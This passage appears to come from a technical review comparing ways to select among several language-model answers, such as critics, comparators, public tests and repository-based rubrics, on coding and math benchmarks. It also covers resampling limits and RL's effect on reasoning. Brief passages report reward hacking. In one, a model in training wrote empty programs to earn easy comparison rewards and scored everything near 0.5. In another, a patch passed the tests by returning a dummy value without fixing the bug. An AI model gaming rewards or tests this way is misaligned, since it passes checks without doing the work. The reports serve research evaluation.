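The two models that read the code found many of the correct programs. The model from the proposer's family fixed 59% of the recoverable problems, not far below the 69% that the public tests fixed. But it also replaced 4.7% of the correct first programs with wrong ones. Since correct first programs outnumbered recoverable problems by about six to one, these errors cancelled about half of its fixes.

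The public tests caused no harm. A correct program should pass every public example, so a filter based on them should rarely discard one. Their results matched the official verdict on 93.0% of the individual programs.

The model-written tests agreed with the official verdict on only 53.1% of programs. About 72% of first programs were correct, so approving every program would probably have matched the official verdict more often. If that share holds for the rest of the pool, at least 19% of all programs were correct but not approved by the written tests. Hu also reports the Matthews correlation, which is 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth and 1 for perfect ones. It was 0.825 for the public tests and 0.248 for the written ones.

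The written tests did little damage despite this low agreement, because the selector kept the first program whenever no program passed. The model produced usable tests for 77% of the pools, and at least one program passed them in only 36%, so the selector rarely replaced the first program. Before running the experiment, Hu predicted that written tests would beat models reading the code. They beat the smaller model but not the one from the proposer's family, and the difference of 0.8 points between those two could easily be chance.

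Some of the public tests may also be among the official tests, and Hu checked for overlap on only 50 problems, so this selector may have used part of the hidden grader. That makes 69% an optimistic figure for selection by execution in general. Execution also requires tests, which a contestant has in the public examples but someone with a new bug report often lacks.

Sunkaraneni and colleagues found that filtering by public tests scored 75.2% on their own LiveCodeBench pools, the same as their judges. The judges used about 408,000 tokens per problem, almost three times as many as were used to write the five programs.

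### Why similar judges can gain or lose

By Hu's formula, a selector breaks even when the ratio of its capture rate to its harm rate equals the ratio of correct first answers to recoverable problems. This also explains why models that read the answers raised accuracy on LiveCodeBench but lowered it on GPQA.

| | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers per recoverable problem | 6.2 | 15.7 |
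| Capture rate | 58.7% | 27.8% |
| Harm rate | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| Capture rate divided by harm rate | 12.5 | 5.2 |
| Change in accuracy, in points | +3.5 | −1.7 |

Both columns are for the selector from the proposer's family. Its harm rate was almost the same on the two benchmarks, but its capture rate was lower on GPQA, where there was also much less to capture. Even at its LiveCodeBench capture rate, it would have lost accuracy on GPQA, because about 12.5 is still below 15.7. With a weaker Qwen proposer, the recoverable share on GPQA fell from 3.0% to 0.7%.

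On difficult MATH problems, Hu started from the majority vote instead of the first answer. The selector from the proposer's family lost 3.2 points. The smaller selector lost 1.9, because it fixed 20 of the vote's errors but replaced 34 of its correct answers with wrong ones. To improve on a vote, a selector needs information that the vote doesn't already reflect. Reading five solutions apparently didn't give these models enough of it, at least in a single choice.

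### When a program can check the answer

At one extreme, the selector can verify whether a candidate is correct, as the Blocksworld plan checker described earlier does. Sunkaraneni and colleagues' judges matched the checker's 99.0%, but generating and judging the plans took 113.7 million tokens over the 598 puzzles. Generating five plans per puzzle and running the checker took 18.1 million, and stopping at the first valid plan would have reduced that to 6.1 million.

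The judges probably did so well because the puzzle gives them all the information they need. With the starting position, the goal and the rules, a model can follow a plan move by move, which is easier than finding one. The same Qwen model gained much less from judging its own answers on four other tasks, where it had five candidates to choose from.

| Task | First answer | Majority vote | Critics | Critics and comparators | Tokens compared with one answer |
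|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 59.5% | 74.6% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 31 times |
| IFEval: following precise instructions | 88.9% | 88.9% | 91.4% | 91.0% | 26 times |
| SocialIQA: questions about social situations | 82.5% | 83.1% | 82.9% | 83.5% | 12 times |
| AlphaNLI: choosing the likelier explanation | 86.2% | 87.0% | 86.3% | 86.3% | 11 times |
| CommonGen: using required concepts in a sentence | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.0% | 28 times |

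On the social and explanation questions, the judge can only apply the same common sense that produced the answers, because there are no moves to replay or calculations to redo. A majority vote does about as well and needs no extra model calls.

CommonGen is a different kind of failure. The comparators had the information they needed, since the prompt lists the required concepts, but used alone they scored 72.7%, even lower than the full procedure. They may have preferred sentences that read more naturally to ones that used every concept. If so, giving them more information wouldn't help, and a program that checks for the required words would be a more sensible selector.

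The miniF2F proofs show what a selector loses when it can't use a checker. Sunkaraneni and colleagues withheld the results of Lean, the proof checker, from the judges to test them alone. The proposer's first proof was correct 19.5% of the time, the judges' choice was correct 25.0% of the time, and the pool of five contained a correct proof 32.3% of the time. In practice, running Lean on all five proofs would achieve the full 32.3%.

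### Writing a checklist from the repository

Most software repairs fall between these extremes. No checker can certify a patch, but the repository contains much evidence about what a good patch should do. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) collected that evidence once per task instead of once per judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored the repository and wrote a rubric, or checklist, for the repair. GPT-5 then graded each patch against it without seeing the repository or running any code.

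The checklist covers where the patch should make changes, whether it meets the request, whether it avoids shortcuts such as weakening tests, and how the code should behave when it runs. Each item has a weight from 1 to 3, and a patch's score is the weighted share of items it satisfies. The selector is still a critic that judges one patch at a time, and it submits the patch with the highest score.

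For a bug in a parser, a checklist based only on the bug report includes the item "Targets code paths handling relational operators". The checklist written after reading the code includes whether the patch adds a method called `visit_Compare` to a particular class, which GPT-5 can check from the patch alone.

Raghavendra and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, with 16 patches per task from each of two Qwen models. They also tested a patch classifier, in which GPT-5 rated each patch using only the patch and the bug report. They tried two other ways for Claude to use the repository. In one, Claude wrote tests and the system ran them. In the other, Claude wrote its own patch, and GPT-5 rated how similar each candidate was to it.

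| Selector | Qwen3-32B | Recovery | Qwen3-Coder-30B | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random patch | 22.6% | 0% | 39.6% | 0% |
| Consensus by text similarity | 33.2% | 37% | 47.6% | 31% |
| Tests written by Claude | 33.6% | 38% | 49.0% | 36% |
| Similarity to Claude's patch | 35.0% | 43% | 49.6% | 38% |
| Patch classifier | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
| Checklist without the repository | 36.6% | 49% | 52.8% | 51% |
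| Checklist from the repository | 40.6% | 63% | 54.2% | 56% |
| Oracle | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% | 100% |

The two checklist rows are the cleanest comparison, because Claude wrote both checklists and GPT-5 did the grading in both cases. Access to the repository added 4.0 points on one pool and 1.4 on the other. On the Qwen3-32B pool, the checklist beat the patch classifier only when Claude had read the code. On the Qwen3-Coder pool, the checklist kept most of its advantage even when Claude had not.

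Claude also read the repository before writing tests, and the system ran those tests on real code, but selecting patches this way worked little better than using text similarity. This fits Hu's result for model-written tests. A test has to run, check for the right output and separate good patches from bad ones, and a mistake in any of these can make it useless. A checklist can still be useful with one bad item because it has many others. The checklist also cost less, at about $0.29 per task for all 16 patches compared with $0.52 for the tests.

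A judge can lose benchmark points by penalizing flaws that the hidden tests don't check. In one Matplotlib bug, saving a figure crashes because the library calls a function without the renderer it needs. A Qwen3-32B patch returned a dummy box of size zero whenever the renderer was missing. The patch passed the hidden tests but got a low checklist score because it avoided the crash without fixing the cause. When GPT-5 reviewed cases where a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7, it classed 54% of the failed checklist items as useful criticism. Choosing another patch then could improve the software but lower the benchmark score.

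Reading the repository helps only if the model can interpret what it reads. When Qwen3-Coder wrote the checklists for its own patches, with the same repository access and GPT-5 still grading, the selected patches solved about 45% of the tasks, recovering roughly 21% of the oracle gap. The patch classifier did better without any repository access.

### Test files and full histories

A selector can also read the tests without running them. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict the test report that a patch would produce, then used it to choose among eight patches per task from their 32-billion-parameter agent. A single run solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified, the selected patches solved 70.8%, and the oracle solved 76.2%, so the selector recovered 64% of the oracle gap.

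However, *SWE-World* (2026) includes the unit tests among the simulator's inputs, so the selector sees the tests but not their results. In the Pylint task mentioned earlier, where the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, this selector could look for the name. Its 64% is therefore not comparable with the recovery of a judge that has only the bug report. Even with the tests, the selector missed more than a third of the gap, which shows how hard it is to predict what code will do without running it. Song and colleagues give the simulator's accuracy as 77.6% in one place and 71.6% in another.

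Another source of evidence is the history of an agent's run, which includes the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and the errors it saw. Hu and Chong (2026), in *SWE-CRITIX*, gave such histories to a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked whether each run had succeeded. Before any special training, the model accepted 85% of the successful runs and 85% of the failed ones, so it could not tell them apart, despite having far more evidence than a patch contains. It rejected only 51 of 14,704 failures, and most of its remaining answers were in an unusable format.

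Hu and Chong then trained the model to use the evidence already in the histories, first on analyses of successful and failed runs and then by reinforcement learning with test results as the reward. The trained critic still accepted 85% of successful runs but only 36% of failed ones. If its verdicts decided pairs, its edge would be about 0.25. Its overall accuracy rose from 57% to 78%, although accepting every run would have scored 66% because two thirds of them succeeded.

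### Selecting or solving

A selector can also use its own ability to solve the problem. It may ignore the candidates' reasoning, work out the answer itself, and pick a candidate whose answer matches. This improves accuracy, but the selector might have done just as well without the candidates.

*Selecting or Solving?* (2026) measures the selection increment, which is a judge's accuracy when it chooses among the candidate answers minus its accuracy on the same questions without them. In the experiments, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answers each multiple-choice question about a video eight times, and a judge watches the video again before choosing.

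The table shows four judges on one fixed pool from Video-Holmes, a benchmark of 1,837 questions. A random candidate is correct 55.6% of the time, a majority vote 58.9%, and the oracle 78.8%.

| Judge | Alone | Choosing | Selection increment | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | 51.8% | +19.3 | −16% |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | 57.3% | +17.6 | 7% |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | 58.6% | +10.9 | 13% |
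| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 62.0% | +7.9 | 28% |

Phi-3.5-Vision, the weakest judge, gains the most from seeing the candidates, but it is still the worst selector and does worse than choosing a candidate at random. GPT-5.6 Sol is the only judge that beats the vote.

This pattern is partly arithmetic. A judge that always copied the majority would score 58.9%, so its increment would be 58.9 minus its score when answering alone. If it could only guess among six options on its own, its increment would be about 42 points, even though it added nothing to the vote. The increment measures how much the judge gains from seeing the candidates. Measuring how much the judge improves selection requires comparing it with a majority vote or a random pick.

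The opposite case occurs on TempCompass, another video benchmark. As a selector, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 gave the right answer 87.2% of the time, eight points above the majority vote. It scored about 88.3% without seeing the candidates, so seeing them made it slightly worse. Some of its answers were also not among the candidates. If only the proposer's answers count, as they would for a selector that must submit one of the candidates, its score falls to 83.3%, about four points above the vote.

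A similar question applies to agentic rubrics. Claude Sonnet 4.5 helped two much weaker models reach 40.6% and 54.2%, but a user with access to Claude could ask it to fix the bug directly. Claude Opus 4.5, a related model, solved 76.8% of the same benchmark with one patch per task in Kwok and colleagues' pool.

### The judge behind the 85%

The highest recovery in Sunkaraneni and colleagues' cross-task comparison is 85%, on MATH problems of levels 4 and 5. Qwen2.5-3B wrote the solutions and Qwen3-1.7B judged them. The judge has fewer parameters but belongs to a newer generation and may be better at math.

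The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives Qwen3-1.7B a score of 93.4% on MATH-500 in thinking mode, in which the model writes out long reasoning before it answers. It gives 77.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a larger relative of the proposer. On a mathematics evaluation in the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen2.5-3B scores 49.4, compared with 56.9 for Qwen2.5-7B.

MATH-500 includes easier problems, so its scores don't transfer directly. But about half of its problems are from levels 4 and 5, and the judge would still get about 87% of those right even if all its mistakes were on them. In the selection experiment, the proposer scored 48.8%, the selected answer 71.2% and the oracle 75.0%. The judge alone might therefore have beaten the oracle, which would make the selection increment strongly negative.

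The selector could also have reached this result by solving each problem itself and picking the candidate that matched its answer. It picked a correct answer on about 95% of the problems where the pool contained one. A judge that could solve 95% of those problems would reach the same 71% this way, without comparing the candidates' reasoning.

The token counts suggest that the judge's outputs were long enough for it to do this. Judging one MATH problem took about 136,000 input tokens and 195,000 output tokens. Each call has to include the problem and at least one solution, which together take roughly 850 tokens, so the judge made at most about 160 calls. Its verdicts therefore averaged at least 1,200 tokens, while the proposer's solutions averaged about 700.

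This argument is weaker if the judge ran without thinking mode. The larger Qwen3-4B drops from 97.0% to 84.8% on MATH-500 without it, and Qwen3-1.7B would presumably score lower, so its advantage over the proposer could be modest. Running Qwen3-1.7B alone on the same 500 problems with the same settings would show how large the advantage is.

Until then, the 85% is good evidence that this pair of models works better than the proposer alone, but poor evidence that a weak judge can recognize answers it couldn't produce. The same doubt applies to the 77% on GSM-Plus, where Qwen3-1.7B judged an even smaller Qwen2.5 model. If the judge works by solving the problem itself, that would also help explain why it did so badly on LLMBar's misleading answer pairs, where solving a maths problem usually doesn't help.

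### When the proposer judges itself

GPT-5.4 nano both wrote and judged the patches in the headline experiment, so the judge was no stronger than the proposer. Only the proposer could open files and run commands. Selection still raised the share of tasks solved from 68.4% for the average patch to about 76%.

The selection increment isn't much use here. Without the candidates, a judge that can't open the repository would have to write a patch for code it has never seen and would almost always fail, so nearly all of its accuracy would count as a benefit of selection. It is fairer to compare nano's accuracy as a judge with its own performance as an agent, which it beat by almost eight points.

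The gain must come from the information in the patches and from the difference between writing a patch and judging one. The eight runs explore the repository differently, and each patch reflects some of what its run found. If seven patches edit one function and the eighth edits another, the comparator has a possible cause to consider that the bug report may not mention. It also only has to pick which of two proposed changes fits the reported failure, without finding the right line itself. Memorized fixes could help the comparator, but the proposer had memorized the same fixes and still failed on many of these runs.

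Self-judging doesn't always work this well. In the repository experiment, Qwen-27B also both proposes and judges the patches, and its edge was only 0.04 when it judged from the patches alone. Its single runs solve nearly as many tasks as nano's, so being able to solve a task is evidently not enough for a model to recognize a correct solution, even its own. Having each model judge the other's pool with the same prompts and number of votes would show how much of the difference comes from the judges and how much from the patches.

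## Choosing better or generating better

Someone who wants more correct answers can sample a weak model many times and select one answer, or use a stronger model once. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, argue that selection often can't raise the weak model's accuracy to the stronger model's, however many samples are drawn. They study a simple selector that has the model write programs until one passes a set of tests, then submits that program.

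### Why unlimited attempts may not be enough

Tests miss some bugs. In one HumanEval task, a function has to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program from CodeGen-6B, an early code model, also cut off everything after each number's decimal point, but it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

More attempts don't make a passing program more likely to be correct, so the system's accuracy can't exceed the precision ceiling, which is the share of the weak model's passing programs that are correct. If a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt is above that ceiling, the weak model can't match it with any number of attempts.

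This ceiling has to be an average over tasks, because the system submits one program per task. Suppose 90% of samples pass on an easy task and all the passing ones are right, while 10% pass on a hard task and all the passing ones are wrong. Then 90% of passing programs are right, but the system always fails the hard task, so its accuracy is 50%.

To find out how often a strong model exceeds the ceiling, Stroebl and colleagues used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to two older sets of short Python problems. The original tests acted as the selector and the extended tests as the hidden grader. They collected at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+, from models as weak as CodeGen and as strong as GPT-4o. They excluded tasks with apparent faults in the tests, which left 150 tasks from HumanEval+ and 321 from MBPP+.

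Models that were weaker on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. For several models, accuracy among passing programs was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on one attempt, so resampling until a program passed could never match GPT-4o. Poor tests caused much of this problem. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct, and the difference between weak and strong models was larger on these tasks. Better tests would raise the highest accuracy each model could reach, probably most for the weak ones.

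### Two error rates that move in opposite directions

Iyengar presents a result from the same data as a replication, but it measures a different rate and seems to show the opposite. Iyengar's rate is the share of wrong programs that pass the original HumanEval tests, while Stroebl and colleagues' is the share of passing programs that are wrong. Iyengar's rate was only 1.5% for Vicuna-7B but 31% for GPT-4o, and its rank correlation with accuracy across 17 models was 0.97.

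Both findings can be true at once. In the example below, the tests accept every correct program.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate (q) | 20% | 80% |
| Share of wrong programs that pass (f) | 5% | 30% |
| Programs that are correct and pass | 20% | 80% |
| Programs that are wrong and pass | 4% | 6% |
| Share of passing programs that are correct | 83% | 93% |

The strong model's wrong programs pass six times as often as the weaker model's, probably because they are closer to being right. But the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs and four times as many correct ones, so its passing programs are still more likely to be correct.

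The argument depends on whether the strong model gets only one attempt or can also use the tests. It scores 80% on a single attempt, and the weak model, whose ceiling is 83%, needs 12 attempts to overtake it. With the tests and two attempts, the strong model reaches 91%, which the weak model can't match however many attempts it gets.

### When a wrong answer costs something

The ceiling is calculated as if a wrong program were no worse than none. In practice, a buggy program that passes the tests may do more harm than an unsolved task. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each correct submission a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They counted 0 when no program passed the tests.

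With a cost, extra attempts can make things worse, because the tasks still unsolved after a few attempts are mostly hard ones. The team's theoretical model shows how quickly this happens. Its parameters match Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval: 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through the model gives these figures for each attempt, if all earlier ones failed the tests:

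| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Correct programs per wrong one, among those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 17% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.6 |

An attempt is worth making only while the number in the last column is higher than the harm of a wrong program divided by the benefit of a correct one. If the harm equals the benefit, the system should stop after two attempts. If the harm is four times the benefit, it should stop after one, and at ten times it should make no attempt.

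In the experiments on real samples, the best number of attempts was often below ten. It was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models when the penalty for a wrong program was 4. With smaller penalties, the Code Llama and Command models benefited from many more attempts than Llama-3.1-70B did, and the team could not explain why. SWE-bench Verified scores don't include this penalty, because a broken patch counts the same as no patch.

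### What a selector could add to the tests

The claim that no budget is enough applies to a selector that only accepts or rejects candidates. A tournament doesn't have this limit if its comparator beats chance on every pair of a correct and a wrong answer, although real comparators don't always meet that condition.

Stroebl and colleagues also asked models to follow rules on naming, commenting and line length. Programs that passed the basic tests but failed the extended ones broke these rules more often than correct programs did. A judge that reads the code therefore has some information that the tests lack, although choosing the program that breaks the fewest rules would be a weak selection method by itself.

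### A small model level with a large one

In the GPT-5.4 nano system, selection did make up for a weaker generator. The system scored 76.4% on SWE-bench Verified, the same score that Sunkaraneni and colleagues cite for Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking, a much more capable Anthropic model. The reported costs were also similar, at $1.05 per task for Opus 4.5 and $1.10 for the nano system with three comparator votes per pair, or up to $1.37 with critics added.

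The team stresses that this is not a controlled comparison. The two results come from different provider settings, caching and budgets, and the Opus 4.5 figure comes from an outside report. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have since been released, so matching Opus 4.5 no longer means matching the best available model.

The comparison also uses a selector only for nano. A user who can afford eight nano runs and a tournament might instead spend a little more on two or three attempts from the stronger model and choose among those. At these prices, nano has no clear cost advantage. Its eight runs can happen in parallel, so the user doesn't have to wait eight times as long. When people run models on their own hardware, memory may matter more than price. On mathematics, the team's small proposer and judge together needed much less memory than a 32-billion-parameter model.

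The result is also consistent with the argument about unlimited attempts. Nano started only about eight points behind Opus 4.5, and its pools contained a correct patch on 79.0% of tasks. No selector working with those pools could match a model that solves 85% in one attempt, and using sixteen attempts in the earlier experiment raised the oracle score by only 0.2 points.

Models with equal benchmark scores may also differ in the quality of their patches. If the SWE-bench tests miss bugs as the HumanEval tests did, and weaker models' passing patches are again wrong more often, more of the patches behind nano's 76.4% would be faulty. Stroebl and colleagues could detect this difference on HumanEval only because they had a second, stricter set of tests.

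### Reading the remaining failures

A better selector can fix a failure only if the pool contains a correct candidate. If the grader finds none, a different proposer, or at least different samples, will be needed, unless the grader is wrong.

In the headline nano experiment, 89% of the failures came from empty pools, but this share differs considerably elsewhere. The table shows the share for each pool, calculated from the scores that Sunkaraneni and colleagues report, using the common selector for the four software pools.

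| Pool | Recovery | Problems with an empty pool | Problems where the selector missed | Selector's share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, GPT-5.4 nano | 69% | 21.0% | 3.3% | 14% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen-27B | 46% | 20.8% | 6.9% | 25% |
| SWE-bench, Qwen-A3B | 58% | 23.4% | 9.5% | 29% |
| SWE-bench, Gemma-31B | 27% | 25.2% | 13.8% | 35% |
| MATH, levels 4 and 5 | 85% | 25.0% | 3.8% | 13% |
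| GSM-Plus | 77% | 16.4% | 8.1% | 33% |
| LiveCodeBench | 46% | 19.0% | 5.8% | 23% |
| miniF2F, hard problems | 43% | 67.7% | 7.3% | 10% |

In every row, most failures come from pools that contain no correct candidate. But selection errors cause two to four times as many failures on the Qwen and Gemma pools as on nano's, so improving the judge would be more worthwhile for those two.

Recovery alone is a poor guide to whether to improve the selector or the proposer. The miniF2F selector recovers less than half of the oracle gap but causes only a tenth of the failures, because the proposer finds no proof for two thirds of the problems. The GSM-Plus selector recovers 77% of the gap but causes a third of the failures.

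The split also depends on the size of the pool. With a single candidate, the selector has no choice to make, so every failure is a failure of generation. On GSM-Plus, the comparator recovered about the same share of the gap at every pool size, but the share of failures due to selection rose from 9% with two candidates to 17% with four and 33% with eight. As the pool grows, some problems gain their first correct candidate, and the selector misses some of these. A large share of pools with no correct candidate can therefore mean that the proposer is weak or that the pool is small. For nano, the proposer is the more likely cause, because doubling the pool hardly helped.

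Best-of-k sampling fails when the pool has no correct candidate or when the selector passes over a correct one. Better generation can help with both failures, while better judging helps only with the second. If training raises the solve rate on a task from one in eight to four in eight, a pool of eight will have four correct candidates on average instead of one. The pool is then less likely to have none, and if a comparator misjudges one correct candidate, another can still win.

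### What pass@1 leaves out

Sunkaraneni and colleagues recommend that evaluations report pass@1, the oracle score, the score with an actual selector, recovery and cost. Pass@1 alone can misrank models for someone who plans to sample and select. On SWE-bench Verified, Gemma-31B's average run beats Qwen-A3B's by about two points, but Qwen-A3B scores six points higher with the common selector.

A published single-run score also underestimates what a determined user can get from a model, by 13 points for Qwen-A3B. The oracle score usually overestimates it, except in formal proof, where Lean can check every candidate and pass@k is therefore the more relevant figure.

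### Writing new answers from old ones

A model can read several saved candidates and write a new one instead of choosing among them. In Singh and colleagues' runs of recursive self-aggregation, the model starts with 16 answers, reads them in 16 groups of four, and writes one new answer from each group. It then repeats the process with the new answers, for ten rounds.

Unlike a selector, aggregation can in principle solve a problem that every original answer got wrong, for example by combining the right method from one answer with the correct arithmetic from another. But Singh and colleagues found that accuracy after aggregation rarely exceeded the oracle score of the original 16 answers. On LiveCodeBench, the oracle score of the pool also fell with each round for both models they tested.

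This is probably because rare correct answers get lost when the model merges them with wrong ones. If the groups are random, a lone correct answer among 16 appears in four groups on average and is left out of all of them only 1% of the time. But each of those groups also contains three wrong answers, and the model may write something closer to the majority, in which case aggregation has the same weakness as voting. After a few rounds the answers resemble each other, so a selector at the end has less to choose from.

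Comparing the original answers worked better than aggregation on one version of LiveCodeBench. Singh and colleagues reached about 76% with 48 comparisons, which was higher than aggregation reached at any point and took fewer model calls. They were testing their own method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

They also combined aggregation with selection. After every two rounds of aggregation, a comparator ranked the 16 answers, and the model wrote the next 16 using only the top eight. On the 2025 AIME, this reached 90% early and settled at 93.3%, in less time than aggregation alone took to reach a similar level. When a critic did the ranking, progress was slower than with no ranking at all. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so 90% and 93.3% differ by one problem, but a ranking that discards good answers would be harmful here, because all later answers build on the ones that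 remain.

### Training one model to write and compare

Changing the proposer requires training. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and an update makes correct answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Singh and colleagues extended this by simultaneously training a four-billion-parameter Qwen model to write programs and to compare them.

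For each problem, the standard method used eight attempts to write a program. The joint method used four attempts to write a program and four to compare pairs of those programs. In each comparison, the model scored both programs from 0 to 1 and earned a reward only for a score within 0.2 of the correct value, which was 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one.

Without the cutoff, the model learned to score every program about 0.5, which avoids large errors but doesn't distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. When both programs in a pair were wrong, the model could also earn easy rewards by writing empty programs and correctly scoring them 0, so the team used only pairs with at least one correct program.

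Joint training improved the comparisons, as expected. It also improved the programs themselves, even though the model practised writing half as many.

| Benchmark | Problems | Gain in pass@1 over standard training |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, version 5 | 279 | 2.9 points |
| LiveCodeBench, version 6 | 131 | 2.7 points |
| CodeContests | 165 | 8.7 points |

The two LiveCodeBench gains amount to about eight and four more problems solved, so only the CodeContests result is large. On CodeContests, the model also scored about six points higher in pass@1 than one trained jointly to write programs and score them individually. The model was worse at selecting when its training comparisons used programs it had written before training began instead of fresh ones. This suggests that a comparator needs training on the kind of mistakes the current proposer makes.

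These results all come from one small model and one training recipe. Singh and colleagues suggest that practice at comparing answers may help the model check its own reasoning as it writes. If so, the model now does some of the selection within a single answer, which makes it harder to separate choosing better from generating better.

### Does reinforcement learning teach or select?

A higher pass@1 can mean that a model solves new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers have argued since 2025 about which of these reinforcement learning mainly does. If it mainly improves reliability, training acts much like a selector, except that it uses known correct answers and takes place before the model is tested.

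In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. The trained model did better with one sample, but the base model overtook it as the number of samples grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead of its trained version at 128 samples.

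A two-problem example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model has solve rates of 0.3 and 0.02, and training changes them to 0.8 and 0. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 40%. But the base model almost certainly solves both problems within 256 attempts, while the trained model never solves more than one. The base model has the higher pass@k from seven samples onward.

Guessing probably doesn't explain the base model's correct answers. Yue and colleagues read its solutions to the 25 hardest GSM8K problems that it solved at all, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The same pattern appeared on programming tasks, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. They also found that the base model was already fairly likely to write the trained models' solutions.

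They then treated the base model's pass@256 as an upper limit and measured how far the trained model's pass@1 fell short of it. This shortfall is similar to the oracle gap that remains after selection. Six training algorithms gave similar results, all far below the limit. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

#### The replies

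Some replies dispute the measure. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and concludes that training does promote correct reasoning. The 24 sound solutions out of 25 suggest that lucky guesses explain little of the result on GSM8K, but such guesses could matter more on harder problems with short numerical answers.

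Other papers have found problems that only the trained model solves. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that a base vision-language model never solved mazes above a certain complexity, even with 512 attempts. After training, it solved about 10% of mazes with two turns. The base model's solve rate on the harder mazes may not be exactly zero, but for practical purposes it can't solve them.

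Training can also make a model able to solve some new problems and unable to solve others it could solve before. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) reports that trained models could still solve about 93% to 99% of the questions that the base model could, but they lost more questions than they gained. On a leg-counting task, ProRL, a model with unusually long reinforcement training, was right 28% of the time in one attempt, compared with 4% for its base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 40% of the questions and ProRL solved 30%.

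*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) attributes the conflicting results to training length. Early training mostly reinforces answers that already work, which can narrow the model's range, while longer training leads it to explore. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some unsolved problems became solvable during training, but the overall pass@256 hid this gain because other problems stopped being solvable. Training only on the problems with the lowest success rate raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

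#### Are the crossings real?

The most careful test of the crossings, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026), required statistical evidence that the trained model is ahead with few samples and behind with many. Of nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used, one narrowly met this standard, and none did after a correction for testing nine models.

However, the test also revealed a bias against the base models. Their answers are longer, so a length limit cuts off more of them, and an unfinished answer counts as wrong. A limit of 8,000 tokens cut off 30.6% of one base model's answers and 12.2% of its trained version's. That pair showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

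Yang then used the longer limit on 1,060 competition problems. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model somewhere between about 10 and 60 samples. One of them was ProRL, so long training doesn't always prevent the loss. Two seven-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

Training had very different effects on problems that looked equally hard. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. The trained model, ProRL, solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On average, training improved performance on hard problems. The whole loss came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer.

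In experiments with another small model, Yang trained four versions by reinforcement learning and tested them with up to 4,096 samples on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 samples and stayed behind. A version trained to imitate worked solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout, which fits what Yue and colleagues found for distillation.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as open. The evidence suggests that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable on problems it could already solve. It also lets the model solve some new problems, and can make it unable to solve a small number that it could solve before.

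#### What this means for a pool of eight

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) points out that repeated sampling is most useful on the lost problems, because the base model solves them only sometimes. If the trained model gives the same wrong answer every time, neither a vote nor a judge can select a correct one.

The trained model is still usually the better proposer at the pool sizes used in most selection experiments. The crossings that Yang confirmed all came after about ten samples, and most experiments with critics and comparators use five to 16. The trained model's pools also tend to contain more correct answers per problem, which makes selection easier.

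The base model's advantage at hundreds of samples assumes an oracle that always picks a correct answer if there is one. A real selector would have to find one or two correct answers among hundreds of wrong ones, and a critic that accepts even 1% of wrong answers would accept several of them. A proof checker or another reliable test can find the correct answers, so the base model may be the better choice for a large pool of samples when such a test is available.
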